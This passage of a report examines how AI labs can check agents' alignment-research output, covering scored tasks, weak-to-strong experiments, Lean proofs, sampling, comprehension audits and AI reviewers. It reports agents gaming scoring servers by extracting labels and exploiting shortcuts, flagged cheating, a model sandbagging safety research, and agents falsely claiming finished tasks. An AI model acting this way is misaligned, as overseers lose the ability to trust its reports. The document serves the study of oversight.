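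The case about volume has the best evidence. More results contain more errors even if the error rate stays the same, and the developers' accounts and the fall in review coverage at the software company suggest that people look less closely when they have more to review. There is no measurement of how many more flaws get through as a result. Volume is also the easiest of these problems to control, because a laboratory can limit how much work it accepts from its agents, but doing so would help much less with flaws that reviewers cannot see.

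Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could replace some of this conjecture with data. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The design resembles the *BMJ* trial, except that the papers would be alignment research instead of clinical trials and an agent would plant the errors. If the organisers also varied the time per paper and included errors planted by people, they could measure what a shorter review misses and whether the AI's errors are harder to find than human ones.

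## Making results cheaper to check

A laboratory can reduce its reviewers' workload by giving agents tasks whose results experts can judge quickly. This works best for tasks with a numerical score and for mathematical claims with a proof that a computer can check. The computer then does most of the checking, and experts check whether the score measures the right thing or the proof establishes the right claim.

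### Tasks with a numerical score

frmsaul recommends delegating tasks with a numeric result that anyone can easily verify, since the person checking then doesn't have to trust the AI system that did the work. Examples include making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, improving a small model's behaviour through training, and auditing games, in which one team hides a fault in a model and another looks for it. These are the crispest of crisp tasks.

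A score lets a team search through many attempts with little review. Suppose the invented team of 20 researchers spends 800 hours designing and testing a scoring program, and agents then submit 1,600 methods. Reviewing every method, at 40 hours each, would take 64,000 hours, or two years of the whole team's time. If the program ranks the methods and the team reviews only the top ten, the total is 1,200 hours, including the time spent on the program. That is 45 minutes per method submitted, but 120 hours per method the team ends up using, three times the 40 hours of an ordinary review. A score therefore saves the most time when good methods are rare and agents must try many to find one.

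Choosing the top scorer also raises the chance of picking a method that exploits a flaw in the score. If each of 150 methods has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw, there is a 78% chance that at least one does, and that method may well score highest. The winner therefore needs a closer look than a typical submission.

Low scores can also mislead, because an agent might sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it could. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A laboratory could spot sandbagging more easily if it knew what to expect from a model of similar ability. Small benchmarks exist for particular research skills, such as AuditBench for auditing models, but frmsaul sees no large one that covers safety research as a whole.

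### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried this approach on an open alignment problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The experiment imitates this with two small language models, the weaker of which stands in for people. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the strong model as close as possible to what it would have achieved with correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

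PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a is the strong model's accuracy after training on only the weak model's labels. If w is 60%, s is 80% and a is 75%, the method has recovered 75% of the gap between w and s.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own place to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its predictions. After 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

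The comparison probably exaggerates the agents' advantage over human researchers. The two people adapted earlier methods instead of inventing new ones, and they spent far less than 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them try many random variations and keep whichever scored best.

Their best method did work on other tasks, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the method recovered 94% of the gap when the models judged answers to maths problems and 47% when they judged code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made results on code worse.

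The team had less success when it tried one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. Performance improved by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The team suspects that its way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't scale, but it does show that a high score on small models wasn't enough to rely on.

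People also had to check whether high scores were legitimate. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. These tricks raise the score without showing how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model.

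The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Some shortcuts in the maths and coding data worked even on the harder held-out test questions, so somebody had to look at how the method got its score to catch them.

Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is their impression, and it applies to methods that people can still follow. They expect agents to produce methods that are harder to follow if training rewards only outcomes. They also put a lot of work into the datasets before the agents started. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not use difficulty to guess the label. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing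 and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Ten measurable alignment failures

The next experiment, in August 2026, was better protected against gaming. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

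Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect one, as a share of the gap between the two. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores zero, even though the ordinary average is 50%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

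They then tested whether the improvements went beyond the benchmarks that the agents had optimised:

- On a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- In Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. The researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods, so selection can't explain this result.

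These are better tests than the April experiment had. But they all compare the trained model with an untrained one, so they show that the failures became less common, not that they became rare.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents with a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while a researcher cost $150.

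But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts and probably owed some of its lead to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

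The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs, too many for people to check by rerunning them. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. An automated monitor compared the paper with the code. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the later version of the study, another automated check flagged 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the check may have missed some cases.

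People did much of their checking before the agents started, by validating the benchmarks and deciding what data the agents could use. They will have to repeat some of this work for more capable models, because the same tasks are easier for those models. Someone also has to judge whether a better score means a safer model. The later version notes that no one tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, that the methods may have damaged abilities the researchers did not measure, and that the 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in the field. Its title is also more cautious than the first version's, dropping the word "reliably" and covering only "well-characterized" failures.

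Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so scoring each attempt would be slow. In 48 hours, an agent can make dozens of attempts if each training run takes 30 minutes, but only one if each test takes two days.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof can reduce human checking even further. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. A person or an AI system states the theorem in that language and then gives the argument. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Reviewers don't have to trust the writer or follow the argument, and they can't miss an invalid step through tiredness.

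Reviewers still have to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the formal statement "the output is always in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this statement. Lean would accept the proof even though the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A reviewer can spot this omission without reading any of the proof, which might be thousands of lines long.

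The definitions behind a statement need the same scrutiny. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AxiomMath's AI agents translated about 7,654 pages of a mathematics reference work into 16 million lines of Lean. Researchers can now use these results to formalise new work, particularly in algebraic geometry, which should make formal proof practical for more of mathematics. But if a definition differs from what mathematicians mean by the term, Lean will still accept valid proofs that use it, even though they are about a different concept.

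### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean.

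If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a formal proof. At the earlier estimate of 28 hours per journal article, refereeing them would take about 6,000 expert hours, and difficult proofs could take much longer. OpenAI had avoided this problem in August with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came with a Lean proof for every result.

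OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the larger release because one of the proofs had a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Trying to formalise the first manuscript would probably have exposed the error before OpenAI published the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

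Mathematicians are now checking the rest, and they first have to work out which manuscripts deserve their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, helps by sorting 103 of the families by subject and marking those that have a Lean proof.

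No institution has taken responsibility for checking all of OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish them, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on the results.

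Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that some are hard to read, and that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. Specialists like these have limited time, and the release gave them hundreds of new claims to assess at once.

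Mathematicians also need to spend some time on the formalised results. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result, but it means that Lean has not checked the argument mathematicians read in the paper.

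A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, concerns the formal statement. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. A committee of physicists withheld the proof and later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit objects that OpenAI announced more than the formal statement contains, not that Lean accepted an invalid proof. Seeing the difference requires knowing the problem well.

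Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worth having, and questions of that kind took up most of the specialists' time on the Erdős problems.

### How much of alignment research this can reach

Formal proof can settle only a small part of alignment research for now. To prove that a model will never deceive its users, someone would first have to define mathematically both deception and every situation the model might encounter. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. Proof is more useful for theorems about idealised agents, or for showing that the software restricting an agent's access to a computer meets its specification.

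Scores can be used to check a wider range of alignment work. Cotton-Barratt divides this work into three types. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments based on a given idea of the aim. Conceptual research involves working out what the aim should be, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work involves making particular AI systems more aligned, for example by improving their training data.

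Empirical research is the best fit for automation, and in both Anthropic experiments agents did it well once people had supplied a way to score the results. Cotton-Barratt expects this kind of automation to arrive without special effort, because it needs nearly the same abilities as automated capabilities research. He would rather people work on what complements it, especially on specifying better what agents should measure.

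Scores can also guide direct work if they are good enough. The August study included an early test in which Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples to get that close. But unlike in the main experiment, it was optimising its results on Petri, so the audit was not an independent test.

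Cotton-Barratt describes a case where this could do harm. Researchers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, optimising for their best metric could produce a worse system than following their best guess about how to train it.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to help in this way, because it has no reliable signal of progress for an agent to optimise. Experts also have to spend much of the time they save on it, since it includes designing the metrics. Most of the agendas of Africa's team still lack a precise question, and no benchmark can speed up agendas like these until somebody has worked out what it should measure.

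Nobody has measured what share of alignment research results could be scored, but the invented team's ceiling depends heavily on that share. Suppose a good score cuts the checking time from 40 hours to 4 for half of the team's results, while the other half still take 40. The average falls to 22 hours, and the ceiling rises from 800 results a year to about 1,450. If the scored half took no expert time, the ceiling would still be only 1,600. If scores worked for 90% of the results, at 4 hours each, the ceiling would be about 4,200.

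These figures leave out the time needed to design the scores, and they assume that the team wants the same mix of results as before. The team could instead let the agents produce many more scored results and spend the time it saves on conceptual work, as Wen and colleagues hope. This would be worthwhile only if the scores measure something that matters for safety.

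## Choosing which results experts examine

Good scores and formal proofs make each result easier to check. A laboratory can also save expert time by checking only some of its results, but then it has to decide which ones to check and how much to trust the rest.

### Random sampling

The simplest method is to pick results at random. If a share f of a large collection is flawed and experts check n results from it, the chance that they find no flaw is

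(1 − f)^n

If 5% of results are flawed, the chance that 59 checks in a row find nothing is slightly under 5%. A team with 59 clean checks can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the flaw rate is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a flaw rate of f takes about 3/f clean checks. The table shows how much time this takes the hypothetical team of 20 researchers, at 40 hours per check.

| Flaw rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Expert hours | Share of the invented team's year |
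|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 560 | 2% |
| 5% | 59 | 2,360 | 7% |
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 | 3.7 years |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the collection. If 59 checks find no problems, they support the same conclusion about a collection of 8,000 results as about one of 80,000. Most other ways of using expert time require more of it as the agents' output grows.

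The 59 checks support the 5% limit only if they find no flaws. A plan that tolerates one flaw needs 93 checks to support the same limit. If 20% of results are flawed, as in the earlier example, 59 checks will find about 12 flaws. The team then knows that it can't rely on unchecked work, but it still doesn't know which of the unchecked results are sound.

These figures also hold only if checks never miss a flaw. Under the search formula used earlier, a 40-hour review catches 86% of flawed results, so the team would need 68 clean checks instead of 59. A 4-hour review catches only 18%, so the team would need 330 clean checks, but these would take 1,320 hours in total instead of 2,720. Shallow checks can therefore take less reviewer time to estimate a flaw rate, even though they are a poor way to show that a particular result is sound. However, the team has to know what share of flaws its checks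 catch. If it overestimates that share, its agents will look more reliable than they are. Checking more results also won't reveal flaws that reviewers cannot see.

### Why a clean sample does not clear a particular result

Suppose a decision to release a model rests on ten results that nobody has checked. If the flaw rate is 5%, the chance that all ten are sound is 60%. To raise that chance to 90% through sampling alone, the team would have to show that the flaw rate is below about 1%, which would take 299 checks that find no flaws and 11,960 hours. On the earlier assumptions, the team could instead reach 90% by spending 630 hours checking those ten results directly.

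The ten results may also differ from the average. A team often builds a safety assessment on unusually strong or relevant findings, and a result can look strong because something went wrong in the experiment. The estimated flaw rate also goes out of date, because the rate may change with a new model or a new kind of task.

Sampling is better suited to deciding whether a whole class of routine work, such as reruns of an established evaluation, needs less review. When a decision depends on a few results, someone has to identify those results and examine them.

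### Importance, surprise and stated doubt

Selecting by importance means checking whatever the decision depends on. Someone has to trace those dependencies and can get them wrong. For example, a safety assessment might list ten papers but omit the small program that processed the data for all of them, so experts would review the papers without checking the program.

Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick a few key papers for a safety assessment, so that people have fewer correlated results to combine. They warn that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers matter. An agent with a mistaken theory of how models behave might well leave out the paper that contradicts that theory.

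Another method is to check results that differ from what someone expected. For its 2026 meeting, the conference ICML had authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and it flags papers for extra attention when the authors' rankings and the reviewers' scores differ widely. An alignment team could similarly have experts predict results in advance and then examine the ones that surprised them.

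Experts who re-examine only surprising results will miss false results that match what everyone expected. In a fictional case from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer evaluating a model before release sees a six-point swing on one reasoning benchmark. He reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine, gets a figure in the usual range, and reports that one without finding out what caused the swing. He would have had no reason to rerun the test if the first figure had been in the usual range. A team that works this way will tend to discard results that contradict its expectations and keep errors that confirm them.

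Agents could also state how confident they are in each result, and experts could check the most doubtful ones. This works only to the extent that agents are less confident in the results that are wrong. An agent that misunderstands what a metric measures will be confident about every result that uses it, and an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task, as some already do, will not flag that claim as doubtful.

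Even excellent flaw detection can leave many flawed results unchecked when output far exceeds review capacity. Suppose the invented team receives 8,000 results, 1,600 of them flawed, and can check 800. If it checks the 800 that the agents say they doubt most, and all of those are flawed, the other 7,200 still include 800 flawed results. The flaw rate is then 11% among the unchecked results, compared with 20% in the full set. If only 60% of the checked results are flawed, the rate among the rest is 16%.

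Importance is therefore the best starting point for choosing which results to review in a safety assessment, because only the results the team uses need to be sound. Surprise and doubt can help reviewers decide where to look within those results, but the absence of surprise or doubt is much less useful as a reason to trust the rest.

### Checking the selection rule

A selector's mistakes are hard to notice because nobody looks at the results it passes over. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) include a remedy in their design for conference reviewing. They estimate that reviewing the 30,709 papers NeurIPS received in 2026 took about 184,000 expert hours, at two hours per review. Three-quarters of that time went to rejected papers.

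In one design for conference peer review, an AI system first screens out the fifth of papers it rates weakest. Researchers then rank short summaries of the rest, ten at a time, until twenty people have ranked each paper. Only the top 30% of all submissions receive full reviews. To check the AI system, the organisers send a random 5% of the papers it screened out to the ranking stage. At the size of NeurIPS this is about 300 papers, enough to estimate roughly how many good papers the system screens out.

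The invented team could do the same by using 59 of its 800 yearly checks, or 7% of its review time, on results that its selection rule would skip. If it finds serious flaws in skipped results that a decision depended on, it will know that the rule is failing.

In simulations, the staged design takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that belong between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under current reviewing. If readers judge summaries with three times as much random error as assumed, it still accepts 85.8%. A version that uses only 2 hours per submission matches the accuracy of current reviewing, but becomes less accurate than current reviewing once the readers' random error doubles. A selection process that saves as much time as possible may therefore leave no margin for mistakes.

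All of these figures come from a model, and no conference has tried the full design. The model also treats whatever readers agree on as quality, so it can't show whether the selected papers are correct. When readers share part of their error, the 95.5% falls to 81.5%. Replacing the twenty readers with twenty copies of an AI model would be cheap, but the copies would probably share many mistakes with each other.

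### Limits on submissions

Some organisations, including machine-learning conferences with heavy reviewing loads, limit how much work reaches their reviewers. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). For 2027 it limits authors to 20 papers, while the computer-vision conference CVPR allows 25. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists other limits, including 12 papers a year at a database conference and six grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health.

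The conference caps probably do little to reduce the load. Arbuzov and colleagues cite ICLR's count that fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers in the previous cycle. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) also suggests that research teams would mostly get round a cap by dropping names from their author lists and submitting the same papers. At ICLR 2025, one person appeared on 42 papers, but nobody was first author on more than seven.

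A cap can also hit the wrong people. Shah points out that a junior researcher may be unable to submit a paper because a senior co-author has used up their quota. Splitting the cost of a paper equally among its authors would help, but it would reward people for adding names. Shah's solution is to make the cost fall more slowly as the number of authors, a, rises:

cost per author = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a

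Here N₁ is each author's budget, which equals the number of papers that someone who always works alone may submit. N∞ is the most that anyone may submit, however many co-authors they have. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a paper with five authors takes 0.49 from each author's budget of 2, so someone who only writes such papers can submit four. The rule rests on a model of academic credit in which the lead author's share is 1/H. Adding co-authors reduces the amount taken from the lead author's budget no faster than it reduces their credit, so the lead author gains nothing by adding them.

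Laboratories would face a cruder version of this problem. A quota for each agent would restrict little, since anyone can start another copy, so the limit would have to apply to the person or team that directs the agents.

ICLR has also tied submissions to the supply of reviewers. In 2027, an author may submit at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. In the simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule saves about 4% of reviewing hours and blocks 3.6% of papers, most of which have a lead author who is new to the field. Limiting lead authors to their two best papers saves 24% of the hours, but it also blocks about 6% of the papers in the top 3%, even though authors in the model judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does.

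Open-source projects receive AI-written code from strangers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code. Of these, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Of the 171 usable answers to a question asking for new team rules, 30 proposed controls on volume. One respondent wanted a soft limit on how many AI-written pull requests a contributor could have open at once, and another wrote "No unsolicited PRs, ever."

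These are proposals, and the survey does not show how well such limits work. Most respondents preferred setting conditions to refusing contributions. If they suspected that a newcomer was submitting AI-written code and did not intend to stay involved, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change before reviewing it. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three-quarters of those policies required some human involvement.

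A limit of 800 submissions a year would stop the invented team's queue from growing, but the agents or the people directing them would then have to choose which 800 of the 8,000 results to submit. This can work well if they know the weaknesses of their own results, and the limit gives them a reason to look for those weaknesses before submitting. It works badly if they choose the results that look most impressive. If a person had to understand each result before it was submitted, someone would at least be in a position to judge whether it was as good as it looked.

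### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding with a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors choose a research "contribution" and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. A contribution is any work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. It may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

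The auditors decide what to examine. Bodkin and colleagues want them to be outside experts who spend months inside the laboratory, with access to its code, plans and experiments. The auditors may choose a contribution because it is important or new, because the records suggest that few people have read it, or at random. Some choices should be random so that the auditors can see trends. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

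Next, the auditors read the code, design documents and decision records without telling the contributors. They can drop an audit at this stage if the records show that the contributors understand the work well, unless they chose the contribution at random. If the audit goes ahead, they call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on, what they found and how it could fail. They can use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after approving the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. No single person has to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer for each important aspect. The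 required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and the process and reasons behind decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Model internals and the root causes of a model's behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap causes a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the contributors have closed the gap. An executive becomes responsible for this. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release systems, and the laboratory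 must roll back the affected releases.

Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force while they do. A laboratory that fails to hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does, so delaying doesn't help. Individual researchers face no disciplinary action, which should give them less reason to bluff.

### What the audits test

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two fictional audits. One concerns the program described earlier that filled in missing safety scores for unfinished training runs. The team leader explained the overall design well and gave good reasons for it. An auditor found the problem only by asking what happened to a run that stopped early and then asking to see the relevant code, and the contribution failed the audit. A fixed list of questions could easily have missed the problem.

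The other audit covers the engineer who reran the surprising benchmark. He could not justify leaving out the first run, and rerunning the test under different conditions did not show that the second figure was right. He still passed because he knew what he had done and could reason about its weaknesses when asked. Under this scheme, errors of scientific judgement lead to recommendations but do not count as failures of comprehension.

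This is a serious limitation for alignment research. The audit requires deep understanding of code and process but only familiarity with findings, whereas a safety assessment depends heavily on what the findings mean. Someone could pass the audit by understanding exactly how an experiment counted formal words, yet mistakenly believe that this measured a model's personality. A pass shows that someone is in a position to notice and correct a mistake, but experts still have to judge whether the conclusion is right.

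An audit also takes about as much expert time as a careful review. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months. That comes to about 1,000 auditor hours, plus 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding the time to train the auditors and give them access to the laboratory's systems. Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 auditor hours, slightly more than the invented team's 40-hour check, although an audited contribution may cover far more work than one result.

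Most of the saving would come from auditing only a few contributions. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more of what their agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

Nobody has yet piloted the audits. A pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits are bad at detecting when they don't. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, which would make a pilot easier, but neither promise includes tests of what staff understand.

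### Condensing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent periodically produce a small number of new research outputs that capture the lessons of a whole body of work, a process they call "compactification". The agent would design these outputs to be as informative as possible. Experts could then check them instead of a selection of existing papers.

The condensed version scores higher the more of the original research's conclusions a separate agent can predict after reading only that version. For example, if agents have run 500 experiments on when models lie, a good condensation might be a short account of the conditions that lead to lying, with one or two new experiments that demonstrate them. Developers could train agents to achieve higher scores.

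If an agent condensed many results into a few outputs, experts would have much less to read, and a safety assessment would combine fewer pieces of evidence, with fewer hidden connections between them. For example, if the agent condensed the hypothetical team's 8,000 results into 20 outputs, the team could spend 100 hours on each and use only 6% of its hours for the year.

The score measures how faithfully the condensed version represents the original research, but that research may be wrong. If all 500 experiments used the same faulty test for lying, the condensed version would score well by reproducing the faulty conclusions. Experts might find the fault more easily in two experiments than in 500, but only if the condensed version makes visible the shared assumption that the test works. The score gives the agent writing it little reason to do that, because if both agents take the assumption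 for granted, the writer can leave it out and the reader will still predict the conclusions correctly.

An average score can also hide rare exceptions. If 990 of 1,000 results are reassuring and ten are warnings, a condensed version could lead the second agent to predict "reassuring" every time. The agent would then be right in 99% of cases but miss all ten warnings. To give the warnings more weight, someone would have to decide in advance which conclusions matter most. If an agent made that choice, people would again have to trust its judgement.

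People could compare the condensed version with a random sample of the original results. If it correctly predicted all 59 results in a sample of that size, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it misrepresents fewer than 5% of the originals. But there would be a better than even chance that the sample contained none of the ten warnings.

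## Handing part of the checking to AI

Experts still do all the reading when a laboratory samples, ranks or condenses its agents' results. AI systems could take over some of it by flagging faults for people to judge, or by arguing about a result in front of a person who decides which side is right. A laboratory could also trust the AI researcher enough to stop checking each result. That would save the most expert time but do the most damage if the trust were misplaced.

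### AI reviewers that flag faults

AI already routinely flags faults in software. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old code changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The reviewer therefore seems to notice bugs that engineers miss. The estimate doesn't show how many bugs the engineers caught that the reviewer would have missed, which a company would need to know before it stopped having engineers review code.

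Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement, reports that the AI reviewer finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. However, engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and Anthropic sells the tool. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service. Changes like this usually get a quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

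AI comments are useful only if people act on them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at the ICLR 2025 conference. An AI system read about 20,000 peer reviews and sent the reviewers private suggestions, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of original and revised reviews, two researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time, though these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the AI's suggestions. The papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly.

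Some reviewers will use AI advice, and the advice cost only about 50 cents per review. But the AI was commenting on the reviews, not looking for errors in the papers. It rarely even told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because its designers wanted it to do so only when it could quote a passage that proved the point.

### What AI reviewers catch in papers

Other teams have planted errors in papers and measured how well AI reviewers find them, as the *BMJ* trial did with human reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning.

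| Test | Papers | Errors caught by the best system | Errors caught by the worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | 71.6% | 12.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 70.6% | 2.3% or less |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81.1% | 1.7% |

The best AI systems did far better than the *BMJ*'s human reviewers, who caught about three in ten major errors in just under two hours. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors differed, and many of the errors planted for AI were slips a reader could find by comparing two passages. Still, a laboratory that can spare only two hours per result would probably catch more of these slips if it ran a good AI reviewer first.

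The AI reviewer would have to be chosen carefully. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points, and two small open models built for reviewing caught almost nothing. Tools also made a difference. In astrophysics, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. A coding agent caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in the same field by writing and running its own checks.

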